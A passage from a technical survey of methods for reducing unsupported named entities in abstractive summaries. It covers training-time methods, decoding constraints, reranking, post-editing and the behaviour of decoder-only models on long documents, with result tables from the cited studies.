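Filtering left LED with 1,798 training papers, compared with 135,155 articles for BART on XSum. This small training set could explain why JAENS did worse than filtering alone. Both versions used the same papers, but JAENS also required LED to learn to choose important entities, write them in a new format and then use them. Training on larger samples would test this explanation directly, but Rehman and colleagues used only one sample size.

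The filter also damaged the abstracts more than the news summaries. It cut the average training abstract from 7.3 to 4.3 sentences but hardly shortened the CNN/DailyMail summaries. The remaining sentences may not follow from one another, and training on them teaches the model to write less. METEOR, which gives more weight than ROUGE to covering the reference's content, fell from 32.1 to 27.4 after filtering, as one would expect if the generated summaries had become shorter.

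The entity recogniser probably contributed to these deletions because it marked many unimportant phrases. The more phrases it marks in a sentence, the more likely one is to lack a match, which makes the filter delete the sentence. The same phrases also go into the training lists, so LED has to predict a long series of technical terms, whereas BART had to predict about two names on XSum. A long list also leaves less of the 512-token output for the summary.

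Rehman and colleagues also converted all text to lower case and removed punctuation. This removed the capital letters that distinguish many names from ordinary words, and made the text unlike the text LED was pretrained on. All three versions used the same text, so this preprocessing alone cannot explain the differences between them. But it could have harmed JAENS more than the others, because JAENS depends on recognising names.

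Testing on filtered references does not explain the drop in ROUGE. All three models were tested on the same papers, and filtered references should have favoured the models trained on filtered abstracts. Yet the model trained on the original references scored highest.

The experiment therefore weakens the case for using JAENS on small, noisy scientific datasets, but it does not settle whether an entity list would help LED with more data and a better recogniser. JAENS also has no step that checks the list against the source. FROST's results suggest that this matters, because its gains in entity precision came from checking its entity chain against the source.

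### Three methods without a list

Other researchers have tried to make models favour the source's entities without having them write a plan. Zhang, Yavuz and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Abstractive Summarization via Entity Coverage Control*, label each training document with a code showing how many of the reference summary's entities appear in the document. Berezin and Batura (2023), in *Named Entity Inclusion in Abstractive Text Summarization*, further pretrain BART to fill in missing names. Xiao and Carenini's SpanCopy component lets PEGASUS copy whole names from the source.

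All three studies include research papers. The table shows precision-source and ROUGE-1 without and with each method.

| Method | Base model | Dataset | Precision-source (%) | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity coverage control | BART | PubMed | 74.3 → 76.4 | 43.4 → 43.5 |
| Named-entity pretraining | BART | arXiv | 86 → 93 | 35 → 36 |
| SpanCopy | PEGASUS | PubMed | 67.0 → 68.9 | 46.1 → 46.2 |
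| SpanCopy | PEGASUS | arXiv | 52.7 → 56.9 | 44.2 → 44.1 |

None of these methods lowered ROUGE-1 by more than 0.2 points, whereas JAENS did. The studies used different recognisers and matching rules, so the sizes of their gains are not comparable. The models probably processed only the beginning of each long document. Berezin and Batura give BART's limit as 1,024 tokens, and the other two studies report no extension of BART's or PEGASUS's usual limit of about 1,000. The precision-source scores may therefore count some guessed names as correct because they happen to appear in the unprocessed text.

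#### Entity coverage control

Zhang and colleagues calculate the precision-source of every training reference and divide the examples into three groups of roughly equal size. They place a code for low, medium or high coverage before each source document. At test time, they give every document the "high" code, so the model can learn from all the references while imitating the better ones.

On XSum, the method raised precision-source from 54.1 to 59.4 per cent. Filtering raised it to 70.5 per cent, but lowered ROUGE-1 by 2.6 points, compared with 1.0 for the method. The code itself had an effect, since the same model scored only 51.3 per cent with the "low" code. The average number of entities per summary hardly changed, so the model did not improve its score by naming fewer entities. In a human evaluation of 50 XSum summaries, the share judged faithful rose from 15 to 28 per cent.

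The gain on PubMed may be small because the threshold for "high" was lower there. The groups were equal in size, so a reference needed a precision-source of only about 50 per cent to enter the top group, compared with 66 per cent on XSum. With the "high" code, BART was therefore still trained to imitate many references in which a large share of the entities had no match in the source.

#### Pretraining on named entities

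Berezin and Batura trained a recogniser to find scientific entities, such as methods and metrics, and masked each one in arXiv papers with a probability of 0.5. They trained BART to restore the masked entities before training it to summarise. The comparison model was trained with ordinary masking.

This task may have trained BART to look for names in the source rather than guess them, because research papers repeat their main terms. If a term occurs four times in the input and each mention has an even chance of being masked, the chance that all four disappear is 1 in 16. Otherwise, BART can find the term elsewhere in the text. Berezin and Batura did not test this explanation.

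The result needs a stronger test. The recogniser's F1 score was only 0.51 on its own test, so the counts contain many errors. The pretraining used 215,912 papers, the size of the whole dataset, so it probably included the test papers. The study also did not measure whether the new model simply copied more text.

#### SpanCopy

SpanCopy lets the decoder choose from the entities in the source as well as from its vocabulary. It represents each entity by the average of the encoder's vectors for the entity's tokens, so the decoder can select "Northfield Transit Authority" in a single step. Copying the whole name at once prevents the decoder from starting a name correctly and then generating a wrong token, as apparently happened with "Zac Goldwin".

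A gate, g, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between writing and copying. If v is the list of scores for the vocabulary and e the list of scores for the source's entities, the final probabilities are

softmax([(1 − g)v, g e])

where softmax converts all the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The model can still spell out an unsupported name from ordinary tokens. Even when g is 1, each token keeps a score of zero, which softmax turns into a small positive probability.

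On XSum, SpanCopy's gains depended on the training data. It raised precision-source by only 0.7 points when trained on the full dataset, but by 7.0 points when trained on examples whose references contained no unmatched entities. If many of the names in the references are not in the source, the model has fewer chances to learn to copy. On arXiv, the gain was about 4 points with either version of the data.

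Xiao and Carenini also added a component that estimates how likely each source entity is to belong in the summary, and used these estimates to adjust the copying scores. Compared with SpanCopy alone, this reduced precision-source by 2.0 points on the full PubMed dataset and 2.7 points on the full arXiv dataset. In their cleaned arXiv data, a paper contains 162 entities on average and its abstract only 2.3. They suggest that the estimates may have added more noise than guidance because so few of the many candidates belong in the summary.

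## Can unsupported names be blocked or repaired at generation time?

Some methods leave the trained model unchanged and instead steer the decoder as it writes, choose among several finished summaries, or edit the summary afterwards. FROST's drop step intervenes earlier, correcting the plan before the model writes the summary.

### Rejecting tokens during decoding

King and colleagues wrote nine three-sentence reports of a fatal fire, using made-up places, and gave them to BART. All nine summaries contained an invented location. Their decoding method, PINOCCHIO, tries to stop such guesses as they happen. It modifies beam search as follows:

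1. The model proposes its most probable next tokens as usual.
2. PINOCCHIO runs eight yes-or-no checks on each token and rejects any token that fails all of them.
3. If it rejects every proposal, it deletes the last token of each partial summary and searches for another route.
4. If it has to backtrack repeatedly, it can give up and return no summary.

Some checks measure the model's confidence. Others use cross-attention, for example by testing whether the token occurs in the part of the source that receives the most attention. The rest let common or predictable words through. A token needs to pass only one check, so a name the model predicts with high confidence, such as "Khan" after "Sadiq", can pass even if the source doesn't support it.

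Backtracking doesn't help if the model has no good alternative. BART has learned from XSum's references to write a first name every time, even when the article gives only "Mr Graham". PINOCCHIO therefore replaces an unsupported first name with "Mr" or "Ms".

King and colleagues tested the method on XSum and on a new task in which BART describes a scientific concept using papers about it. The papers are too long for BART, so a second model ranks their passages and BART receives the highest-ranked ones. Annotators rated each output for consistency with its source.

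| Task | Method | Outputs rated | Fully consistent (%) | Fluency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | BART | 282 | 28.7 | 4.79 |
| XSum | BART with PINOCCHIO | 211 | 42.2 | 4.65 |
| Scientific concepts | BART | 268 | 20.9 | 4.54 |
| Scientific concepts | BART with PINOCCHIO | 207 | 39.6 | 4.34 |

PINOCCHIO has fewer outputs because it sometimes returned no summary. Withholding the worst summaries would raise the percentages even if the others stayed the same. But the number of fully consistent outputs implied by the table also rose, from 81 to 89 on XSum and from 56 to 82 on scientific concepts, so the method must have improved some outputs.

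The second task is useful evidence because its sources are long, although BART was given only extracts from them. The ratings cover all inconsistencies, not just names. On a larger test set of concepts from Wikipedia, the method produced descriptions for only 2,335 of 5,839 examples and returned nothing for the rest. King and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting about 20 examples from each dataset, and found in early tests that the settings for BART had to be changed for PEGASUS.

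### Favouring tokens that the source makes likelier

Instead of rejecting tokens, van der Poel and colleagues change their scores. When the model is uncertain, their method lowers the score of tokens that would be likely without the source. If the entropy of the next-token probabilities is at least τ, the score is

log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − λ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The first probability comes from the summariser, and the second from a language model given only the summary so far. λ controls the size of the adjustment. Below the threshold τ, the score is only the first term, as in ordinary beam search.

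Suppose a model is summarising the audit report about the Port Ansley bridge and has written "with money from". The numbers below are invented, and each name counts as one token.

| Next token | Probability with the report | Probability without it | Ordinary score | Adjusted score, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.61 | −1.31 |
| Kessler | 0.15 | 0.001 | −1.90 | −1.21 |

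If the other 0.65 of the probability is spread evenly over 100 tokens, the entropy is about 3.9. This is above the threshold of roughly 3.6 that van der Poel and colleagues used, so the adjustment applies and "Kessler" now scores higher than "Canada".

The adjustment favours tokens that the source makes more likely, even when they are wrong. "Delmar" could gain as much as "Kessler", although Delmar Engineering is not paying. The method also does nothing when the model gives a wrong token high probability, because the entropy is then too low to trigger the adjustment.

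On XSum, the effect on BART was tiny. ROUGE-L stayed at 37.2, one automatic factuality score rose from 0.126 to 0.128, and another fell from 0.232 to 0.227. The researchers trust the first score more because its underlying model was trained on XSum, but they had no human ratings. When they rescored existing summaries, the average log-probability fell by 0.13 for the first token in a hallucination and by 0.07 for supported tokens. The larger fall for hallucinations was intended, but they had chosen λ and τ using the same 500 annotated examples.

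Later methods refine this idea. Chae and colleagues compare each token with what is likely in the source's subject area rather than in general text. *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) uses attention to guide which tokens a language model chooses, but its summarisation test used 500 CNN/DailyMail articles, so it gives no evidence about long documents.

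### Choosing among finished summaries

Beam search normally returns its most probable summary, but a checker could choose a different candidate. *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Zhao, Cohen and Webber, 2020) introduces such a checker, HERMAN, for dates, amounts and other quantities. HERMAN reads the article and a candidate summary, and estimates whether the article supports the summary's quantities. The system then returns the candidate with the highest HERMAN score.

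To train HERMAN, the researchers labelled XSum's reference summaries "verified" and made "unverified" copies by replacing each quantity with another of the same type from the article. In XSum, 55 per cent of examples contain a quantity, but fewer than 16 per cent of the test summaries contain one that also appears in the article. In many training pairs, therefore, the article probably contained the "unverified" quantity but not the "verified" one.

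In one successful case, the summariser's top-ranked summary gave the number of cuts to savings rates in the past year as more than 1,500. HERMAN instead selected a candidate with "more than 1,000", which agrees with the article. In an unsuccessful case, it replaced a correct summary about a three-year-old girl with one that gave her age as six.

Three people compared 37 pairs of summaries that differed in one quantity. All three agreed on 19 pairs, preferring the summary selected by HERMAN in 12 and the original in seven. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 36 per cent of the time, so the result is weak evidence of an improvement. In 21 of the trials, at least two people judged both summaries equally unfaithful, and reranking cannot help much when every candidate is wrong.

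Akani and colleagues use a simpler check and many more candidates. They generate 77 summaries of each article with beam search and several kinds of random sampling. They keep the summaries with the smallest share of entities absent from the article and return the most probable one. The check allows for some variant forms of a name.

| Dataset | Selection | Entities absent from article (%) | Summaries with an absent entity (%) | ROUGE-1 |
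|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | Ordinary beam search | 0.5 | 3.9 | 43.7 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Most probable of 77 | 2.6 | 20.6 | 42.0 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Fewest absent entities | 0.003 | 0.035 | 42.2 |
| XSum | Ordinary beam search | 27.7 | 52.5 | 45.3 |
| XSum | Most probable of 77 | 31.1 | 61.2 | 40.3 |
| XSum | Fewest absent entities | 6.9 | 21.5 | 40.2 |

The method removed almost all absent entities on CNN/DailyMail and three quarters of them on XSum. ROUGE-1 fell by about five points on XSum, but most of that loss probably comes from how the researchers generated and ranked the larger pool of summaries rather than from the entity check. Choosing the most probable of the same 77 summaries lowered ROUGE-1 almost as much.

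The remaining 21.5 per cent suggests that for about one XSum article in five, all 77 candidates contained an entity absent from the article. The entity counts also favour the method, because it selects summaries using the same measure. Results were less encouraging in a small human check of summaries of ten XSum articles, where annotators judged that 61.7 per cent of entities were used correctly, compared with 48.7 per cent for ordinary beam search. Many of the remaining errors could involve misuse of entities that do appear in the article, which this method cannot detect.

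### Building a summary from the best sentences

Finding an error-free summary among several candidates becomes harder as summaries get longer. If each sentence independently has a 20 per cent chance of containing an error, a 20-sentence summary has only about a 1 per cent chance of containing none. With 12 independent candidates, the chance that at least one is error-free is about 13 per cent. Real candidates tend to share errors, which lowers that chance further. Yet the 12 summaries would contain 240 sentences, most of them correct.

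Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, therefore select individual sentences. A model generates 12 summaries, and software splits them into sentences and removes exact duplicates. Each sentence i gets a score uᵢ, which combines its overlap with the source and MiniCheck's estimate that the source supports it. Each pair of sentences gets a redundancy score Rᵢⱼ. In its general form, the method chooses up to B sentences that maximise

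Σᵢ uᵢ − α Σᵢ﹤ⱼ Rᵢⱼ

where both sums cover only the chosen sentences and α sets the penalty for repetition. Software then puts the sentences in the order of the source passages they most resemble.

With a budget of two sentences and α = 0.5, the method would summarise the bridge report as "Delmar Engineering will rebuild the bridge" and "The Kessler Foundation will pay". These sentences score 0.9 and 0.7, and their redundancy is 0.1, so the pair scores 1.6 − 0.05 = 1.55. A paraphrase of the first sentence scores 0.8 on its own, but its redundancy with that sentence is 0.9, so the two together score only 1.7 − 0.45 = 1.25. MiniCheck should give "Canada will pay" a low score, so the method should choose the sentence about the foundation instead.

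The main experiments used a related formula that also rewards variety. The table compares ordinary output with selected sentences under the same sentence limit. Multi-News contains groups of related news articles, and PRIMERA is a long-input model for summarising several documents together. The fourth column shows the share of summaries in which FaithLens, an automatic checker, found every sentence supported.

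| Dataset and model | Sentence budget | AlignScore | Every sentence supported (%) | Average words | ROUGE-Lsum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, BART | 3 | 91.7 → 94.8 | 99.2 → 99.7 | 53 → 63 | 40.4 → 36.1 |
| Multi-News, PRIMERA | 5 | 52.7 → 75.4 | 67.4 → 88.3 | 103 → 114 | 36.4 → 30.4 |

The gains were much larger on Multi-News, where the ordinary summaries were less faithful. The selected sentences contained more words in total, so shorter summaries do not explain the gains. Selection did not use AlignScore or FaithLens, so their scores are better evidence than MiniCheck's, though all three could make the same mistakes.

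In 100 blind comparisons on CNN/DailyMail, half with BART and half with Llama 3, people preferred the selected summary 61 times and the ordinary one 26 times. They rated the selected summaries slightly lower for coherence. A sentence from one candidate may depend on another sentence that the method left out. A supported sentence such as "It will pay for the work" becomes false if it follows a sentence about Delmar Engineering instead of one about the foundation.

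Wang and colleagues also ran tests on 100 long interviews and council meetings, where BART's AlignScore rose from 81.2 to 90.2. They did not count entities or test scientific, legal or clinical documents.

### Replacing a name afterwards

If every candidate contains an invented name, a system can edit the summary instead. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, replace the name with one from the source. Their procedure has three steps:

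1. An entity recogniser finds names and quantities in the summary, and software checks whether similar ones occur in the source.
2. For each absent entity, the software makes new versions of the summary by inserting source entities of the same type.
3. A classifier based on BART scores the new versions and the original, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

One XSum summary had Tranmere Rovers signing "midfielder Alfreton" on loan. The recogniser labelled "Alfreton" a person, but no one of that name appeared in the article. The classifier chose a replacement from the people who did appear there. It selected "Mooney", the player the club had signed, which corrected the extrinsic error and made the statement supported by the article.

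Another summary began "Helmut Kohl, who has died at the age of 87". The article did not contain 87, so the procedure replaced it with 39, a number from the article. Kohl did die at 87, so the edit replaced a true but unsupported detail with a false one and turned an extrinsic hallucination into an intrinsic one.

The procedure could not have found the right answer here, because every replacement has to come from the source and the source did not give Kohl's age. The best available choice was to keep the original, but little in the classifier's training prepared it for that decision. Chen and colleagues trained it on reference summaries whose entities all appeared in the article, paired with copies in which another entity from the article replaced the correct one. It learned to distinguish a correct source entity from an incorrect one, but its training data included no cases in which the source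 lacked the correct entity.

On XSum, the method changed 13.3 per cent of BART's summaries. Experts judged a random sample of 95 of these before and after the change.

| Judgement | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 23.8 | 59.5 |
| Extrinsic hallucination | 71.7 | 9.2 |
| Intrinsic hallucination | 1.7 | 29.1 |

The share of faithful summaries rose by about 36 points among those edited, or about 5 points across the whole test set. The final faithful share is quite uncertain, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 12 points. But after editing, almost 30 per cent of the edited summaries contained an intrinsic error. Because every replacement comes from the source, such a system can achieve near-perfect precision-source while putting many names in the wrong place.

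*Multi-Fact Correction in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2020) instead uses a question-answering approach to select replacements from the source. In *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models* (2020), Cao, Dong and colleagues trained a corrector on artificially damaged summaries and found that this training transferred poorly to the errors models really make. Chen and colleagues' classifier also learned from artificial errors, so it may have the same problem.

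#### Deleting instead of replacing

When the source has no correct substitute, deleting the detail is safer. Fabbri, Choubey and colleagues (2022) trained a model to do this using pairs of long sentences and shorter versions, in *Improving Factual Consistency in Summarization with Compression-Based Post-Editing*. Their system marks the unsupported entities, and the model rewrites the summary without them. A suitable edit of the Kohl summary would be "Helmut Kohl, who has died, was one of the driving forces behind Germany's reunification".

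On XSum, deletion improved entity precision by up to 30 per cent while maintaining ROUGE. Applying it after another corrector raised the total improvement to as much as 38 per cent. Like FROST's drop step, deletion removes correct details, such as Kohl's age, as well as errors.

### What changes with a long document?

A long source contains more names that could replace an invented one. If a quarter of the entities have the right type, Xiao and Carenini's counts imply about seven candidates in an average XSum article and about 40 in an arXiv paper. If one candidate is correct and each wrong one has an independent 2 per cent chance of outscoring it, the correct candidate would score highest 89 per cent of the time in the article but only 45 per cent in the paper.

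Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summaries Using Entity Retrieval*, first find source sentences that match the summary, then reduce the number of choices by taking replacements only from those sentences. The corrector in *Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization via Post-Editing* (2022) also receives only selected sentences, namely the three best matches and the two sentences on either side of each, so its input is at most 15 sentences however long the document is.

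The extract fits within a short input limit but can leave out the name. In the earlier example of a long audit report, the finding that "the agency" had not inspected a bridge appears on page 30, but the name Northfield Transit Authority appears only on page 1. A search for the finding would probably return page 30 but not page 1. If the summary attributed the failure to an invented agency, the corrector would detect the error but would not have the right name.

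Checkers have input limits too. HERMAN takes only the first 400 tokens of an article, which would be about 4 per cent of an average GovReport document, so it could reject a correct date or amount because the supporting passage comes later. Chen and colleagues' classifier is based on BART, so it would normally be limited to about 1,000 tokens. MiniCheck and similar models can score passages separately, but they must then find the right passage for each summary sentence.

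Longer summaries also need more checks, and the later sentences may need them most. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that faithfulness was lowest in the latter part of long summaries. *LongSumEval* (2026) proposes checking summaries of long documents by asking questions and using the answers as feedback for a revision. Rewriting a whole summary can introduce new errors, so the revision also needs checking.

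Catching some errors requires checking the whole statement, not just the name. *Mitigating Intrinsic Named Entity-Related Hallucinations of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Shen, Liang and Xuan, 2023) gives an example from CNN/DailyMail. The article attributes a count of 310,000 deaths in Syria to the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, and an estimate of at least 220,000 to the UN. A model's summary attributed the higher figure to the UN. Both organisations and both numbers are in the article, so neither Akani and colleagues' selection method nor Chen and colleagues' search for absent entities would flag the sentence.

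Matching names against the source is practical at any document length, because a computer can search a whole report in a fraction of a second. A deletion system can use the results to identify which names to remove, without first finding the right replacements.

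## Do decoder-only language models make the same error?

Decoder-only language models, such as the GPT and Llama families, have largely replaced encoder-decoder models for general use. They also make claims that their source documents do not support, but most studies report only general error rates, and very few count unsupported names separately.

### One sequence instead of two

Unlike an encoder-decoder model, a decoder-only model has no separate encoder and no cross-attention. It receives a single sequence containing an instruction, the source and the summary so far, and it predicts the next token with probability

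p(yₜ | q, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where q is the instruction. Apart from q, this is the formula for an encoder-decoder model, and it still does not restrict the summary to names that occur in x.

The source enters the calculation differently, however. In cross-attention, the weights on the source tokens always add up to one, however long the summary becomes. In a decoder-only model, source and summary share one set of weights. If αᵢ is the weight of source token i and βⱼ that of summary token j, then, leaving out the instruction,

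Σᵢ αᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼ = 1

so more attention to the summary means less for the source. If every token had the same weight, a 1,000-token source would receive 95 per cent of the attention after 50 tokens of summary and 56 per cent after 800. Real models do not weight tokens equally and can learn to favour the source. But *Decoder-Only or Encoder-Decoder?* (2023) argues from a theoretical analysis that attention to the source does shrink as the output grows, and calls this "attention degeneration".

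The two designs also process the source differently. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that tokens in an encoder can attend in both directions, while tokens in a decoder-only model attend only to what came before. If the audit report says "the agency" on page 1 and names it only on page 30, a decoder-only model cannot add the name to its representation of page 1, but it can still attend to both pages when it writes the summary. If the name comes first, a decoder-only model with full attention can link page 30 directly to page 1, which LED's windowed attention cannot do.

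Neither design is clearly better overall. In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained both on the same text, at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters. The decoder-only models used computation more efficiently in pretraining. After instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions, the encoder-decoder models did as well or better on various tasks and ran more efficiently. These results are for general performance and do not show which design adds fewer names.

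### Which causes should carry over?

Unsupported names in reference summaries should matter less, because people usually prompt a decoder-only model instead of fine-tuning it on a dataset such as XSum. They may still have some influence, since developers can include old summarisation datasets in instruction tuning. Truncation should also matter less. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark built from novels, notes that context windows now reach 100,000 tokens or more, enough for almost any government report.

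Decoder-only models should also retain the associations they learn in pretraining, and they should still tend to finish the sentences they start. A model that has written "with money from" has to name a funder, whatever its architecture.

If this is right, a larger share of the remaining errors should be intrinsic. *HALoGEN* gives some support. It tested 14 language models, using 1,278 CNN/DailyMail articles for the summarisation task. GPT-3.5 split the summaries into single facts and checked each one. Of the errors it analysed, 83 per cent were intrinsic, and the other 17 per cent were extrinsic and came mostly from smaller models. The dataset may explain much of this, though, because BART also adds very few entities to CNN/DailyMail summaries.

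Models still add stored knowledge to their summaries. Bao and colleagues found that the worst fault in 21 per cent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries was a "benign", or acceptable, addition, though they deliberately used a difficult sample.

### Errors near the end of a long summary

If a model attends less to the source as it writes, its errors should increase towards the end. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini. The sources were Wikipedia texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, plus arXiv, PubMed and GovReport documents for Llama. Short summaries had 100 to 200 words. Long ones could be up to 30 per cent of the source's length, or about 2,400 tokens for the longest sources.

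The researchers located errors as follows:

1. A language model splits each summary sentence into single facts.
2. An entailment model compares each fact with every sentence in the source and keeps the highest score.
3. The average over a sentence's facts is that sentence's faithfulness score.
4. To compare positions, the researchers divide the summary into five equal parts and average the scores of the facts in each.

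They then subtract the last part's score from the average of the other four. The table gives results for long summaries of Wikipedia texts, including this drop in percentage points.

| Model | Source tokens | 1st part | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Last | Drop at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,000 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 6.5 |
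| Llama 3.1 8B | 8,000 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 10.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 4,000 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 8,000 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 5.5 |

Llama's faithfulness fell toward the end of its summaries for every source length and in every dataset. On PubMed, the score dropped below 0.5 in summaries that reached 45 sentences. The drop was already 11.8 points for sources of 3,000 tokens and did not grow steadily with source length. In short summaries, every model except Mistral showed a milder decline, about the same for short and long sources. Summary length therefore seems to matter more than source length.

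The scores are not error rates, because the entailment model checks each fact against only one source sentence at a time, and a correct fact that combines two can score poorly. The method may therefore unfairly penalise closing sentences, which often draw several points together. When GPT-4 judged whole sentences in Llama's long summaries, it rated 79 to 87 per cent of them faithful.

The researchers scored human-written CNN/DailyMail summaries the same way to test whether summaries naturally become less faithful at the end. Those scores dipped in the middle and recovered, while Llama's fell below 0.6 in the last part. This makes a purely natural decline less likely. But CNN/DailyMail summaries consist of bullet points, which have less need for a general closing sentence.

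#### Is attention the cause?

Llama gave nearly four times as much attention to the last sentence of its summary as to the first or middle one. Mistral, which mostly lacked the drop, gave similar attention to all three. The researchers infer that a model hallucinates more when its attention moves from the source to its own text. The pattern fits the theory of attention degeneration, but it is a correlation, and the detailed comparison covers only two models.

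Their test of four remedies complicates the explanation. They applied each to Llama or a version of it, with sources of 7,000 tokens.

| Method | 1st part | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Last | Drop at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 10.3 |
| Summarise chunks, then merge (BooookScore) | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| Sparse attention (MInference) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 7.0 |
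| Fine-tuning on long outputs (LongWriter) | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 6.5 |
| Favouring the source in decoding (AdaCAD) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 15.8 |

AdaCAD, which strengthens the source's influence at every decoding step, improved the first four parts but left the last one unchanged. If too little influence from the source caused the late errors, AdaCAD should have helped most at the end. It may have failed to do so because a decoding method can only amplify information that the model still extracts from the source.

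Summarising in chunks almost removed the drop. Each partial summary is short, so the model never has to write far from its source. The experiment did not measure how often a chunk lacked a name that appeared elsewhere in the document.

### Errors about the middle of the source

Position in the source may matter too. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2024) tested this on research papers split into five sections and on groups of separate documents. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, and two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Mixtral summarised them, and MiniCheck scored the summaries.

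A summary that omits a section is incomplete, but it can still be faithful. To measure faithfulness separately from coverage, the researchers matched each summary sentence to the section that best supported it and scored it against that section alone. On arXiv, PubMed and two collections of grouped documents, most models' summaries were less faithful to the middle than to the beginning and end. On SummHay, where each example has 100 documents and about 88,000 words, GPT-4o and Claude Opus had lower scores for the middle, but Gemini 1.5 Pro had higher ones.

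The middle of a research paper may be harder to summarise, so the researchers rearranged the sections or documents to put the most important ones first, in the middle or last. The table gives GPT-4o's faithfulness scores, in per cent.

| Dataset | Original order | Important first | Important in the middle | Important last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
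| Multi-News | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Multi-XScience | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

Moving important material to the middle lowered the score on Multi-News and Multi-XScience but raised it slightly on research papers. The weaker results for the middle of papers may therefore be due more to the content of those sections than to their position. On SummHay, the last position was best by a wide margin. Wan and colleagues suggest that models focus on the end once the input is long enough. This is supported by their finding that faithfulness first fell and then recovered as they added the sections of a paper one at a time.

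Instructions to focus on one part of the source helped somewhat, though GPT-4o often failed to follow the instruction to focus on the middle. Summarising parts separately and merging the results made summaries less faithful than the ordinary prompt did. Chunking worked better with Llama, but the summaries here were mostly about 200 words long, so faithfulness declined little towards the end and chunking had little to prevent.

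MiniCheck is a weak tool for such comparisons. On eight long-document datasets with human labels, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful text) was 63.3 per cent, where guessing would score 50. The curves also cover all kinds of unsupported content, so they cannot show whether models invent more names when they summarise the middle of a document.

### Pruned models

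If stored knowledge is a source of unsupported names, removing some of it might help. Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*, tested a related idea with pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero to save computation. One of their methods, Wanda, scores each weight by

S = |W| × ‖X‖

where W is the weight and ‖X‖ measures the size of the inputs it receives. It removes the weights with the lowest scores. The researchers removed half of the weights from five models, including three sizes of Llama 2, and used three automatic metrics to estimate the risk of hallucination.

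The pruned models had a significantly lower estimated risk in 284 of 300 comparisons. Human judges then compared the original and pruned versions of two of the models on their summaries of 100 news articles. Each figure below is the number of articles for which the judges found more of the fault in that version's summary.

| Model | More hallucination | More omission | More repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
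| Llama 2 7B, original | 31 | 5 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B, pruned | 14 | 18 | 9 |
| Mistral 7B, original | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B, pruned | 10 | 13 | 5 |

Pruning clearly helped Llama but made almost no difference to Mistral, and both pruned models left more out of their summaries. The researchers chose these two models because the automatic metrics showed the largest gain for Llama and the smallest for Mistral.

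Chrysostomou and colleagues suggest that pruning removes stored knowledge and forces the model to rely on the source. In most models, summaries that shared more wording with the source also had a lower estimated risk of hallucination. But more copying cannot be the whole explanation, because the estimated risk in the Llama 2 models declined throughout pruning, even though overlap with the source fell until 30 per cent of the weights were gone and rose only after that.

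The source documents averaged between 238 and 634 words, and the models are several generations old. The result is a useful clue about stored knowledge, but nobody appears to have repeated the test with long documents or current models.

### Direct comparisons with BART

In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people check summaries that two fine-tuned encoder-decoder models and six prompted language models wrote of 150 English documents. The documents came from six sources, including GovReport, PubMed and council meetings. Three annotators checked each sentence, and a language model helped them by generating arguments for and against the sentence's accuracy. Completeness is the share of a document's key facts that the summary includes.

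| Model | Faithfulness (%) | Completeness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.4 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 88.0 | 50.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 87.0 | 37.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.2 | 54.8 |
| GPT-4o | 86.1 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.5 | 39.2 |
| BART-large | 77.6 | 25.0 |
| mT5 | 12.3 | 3.8 |

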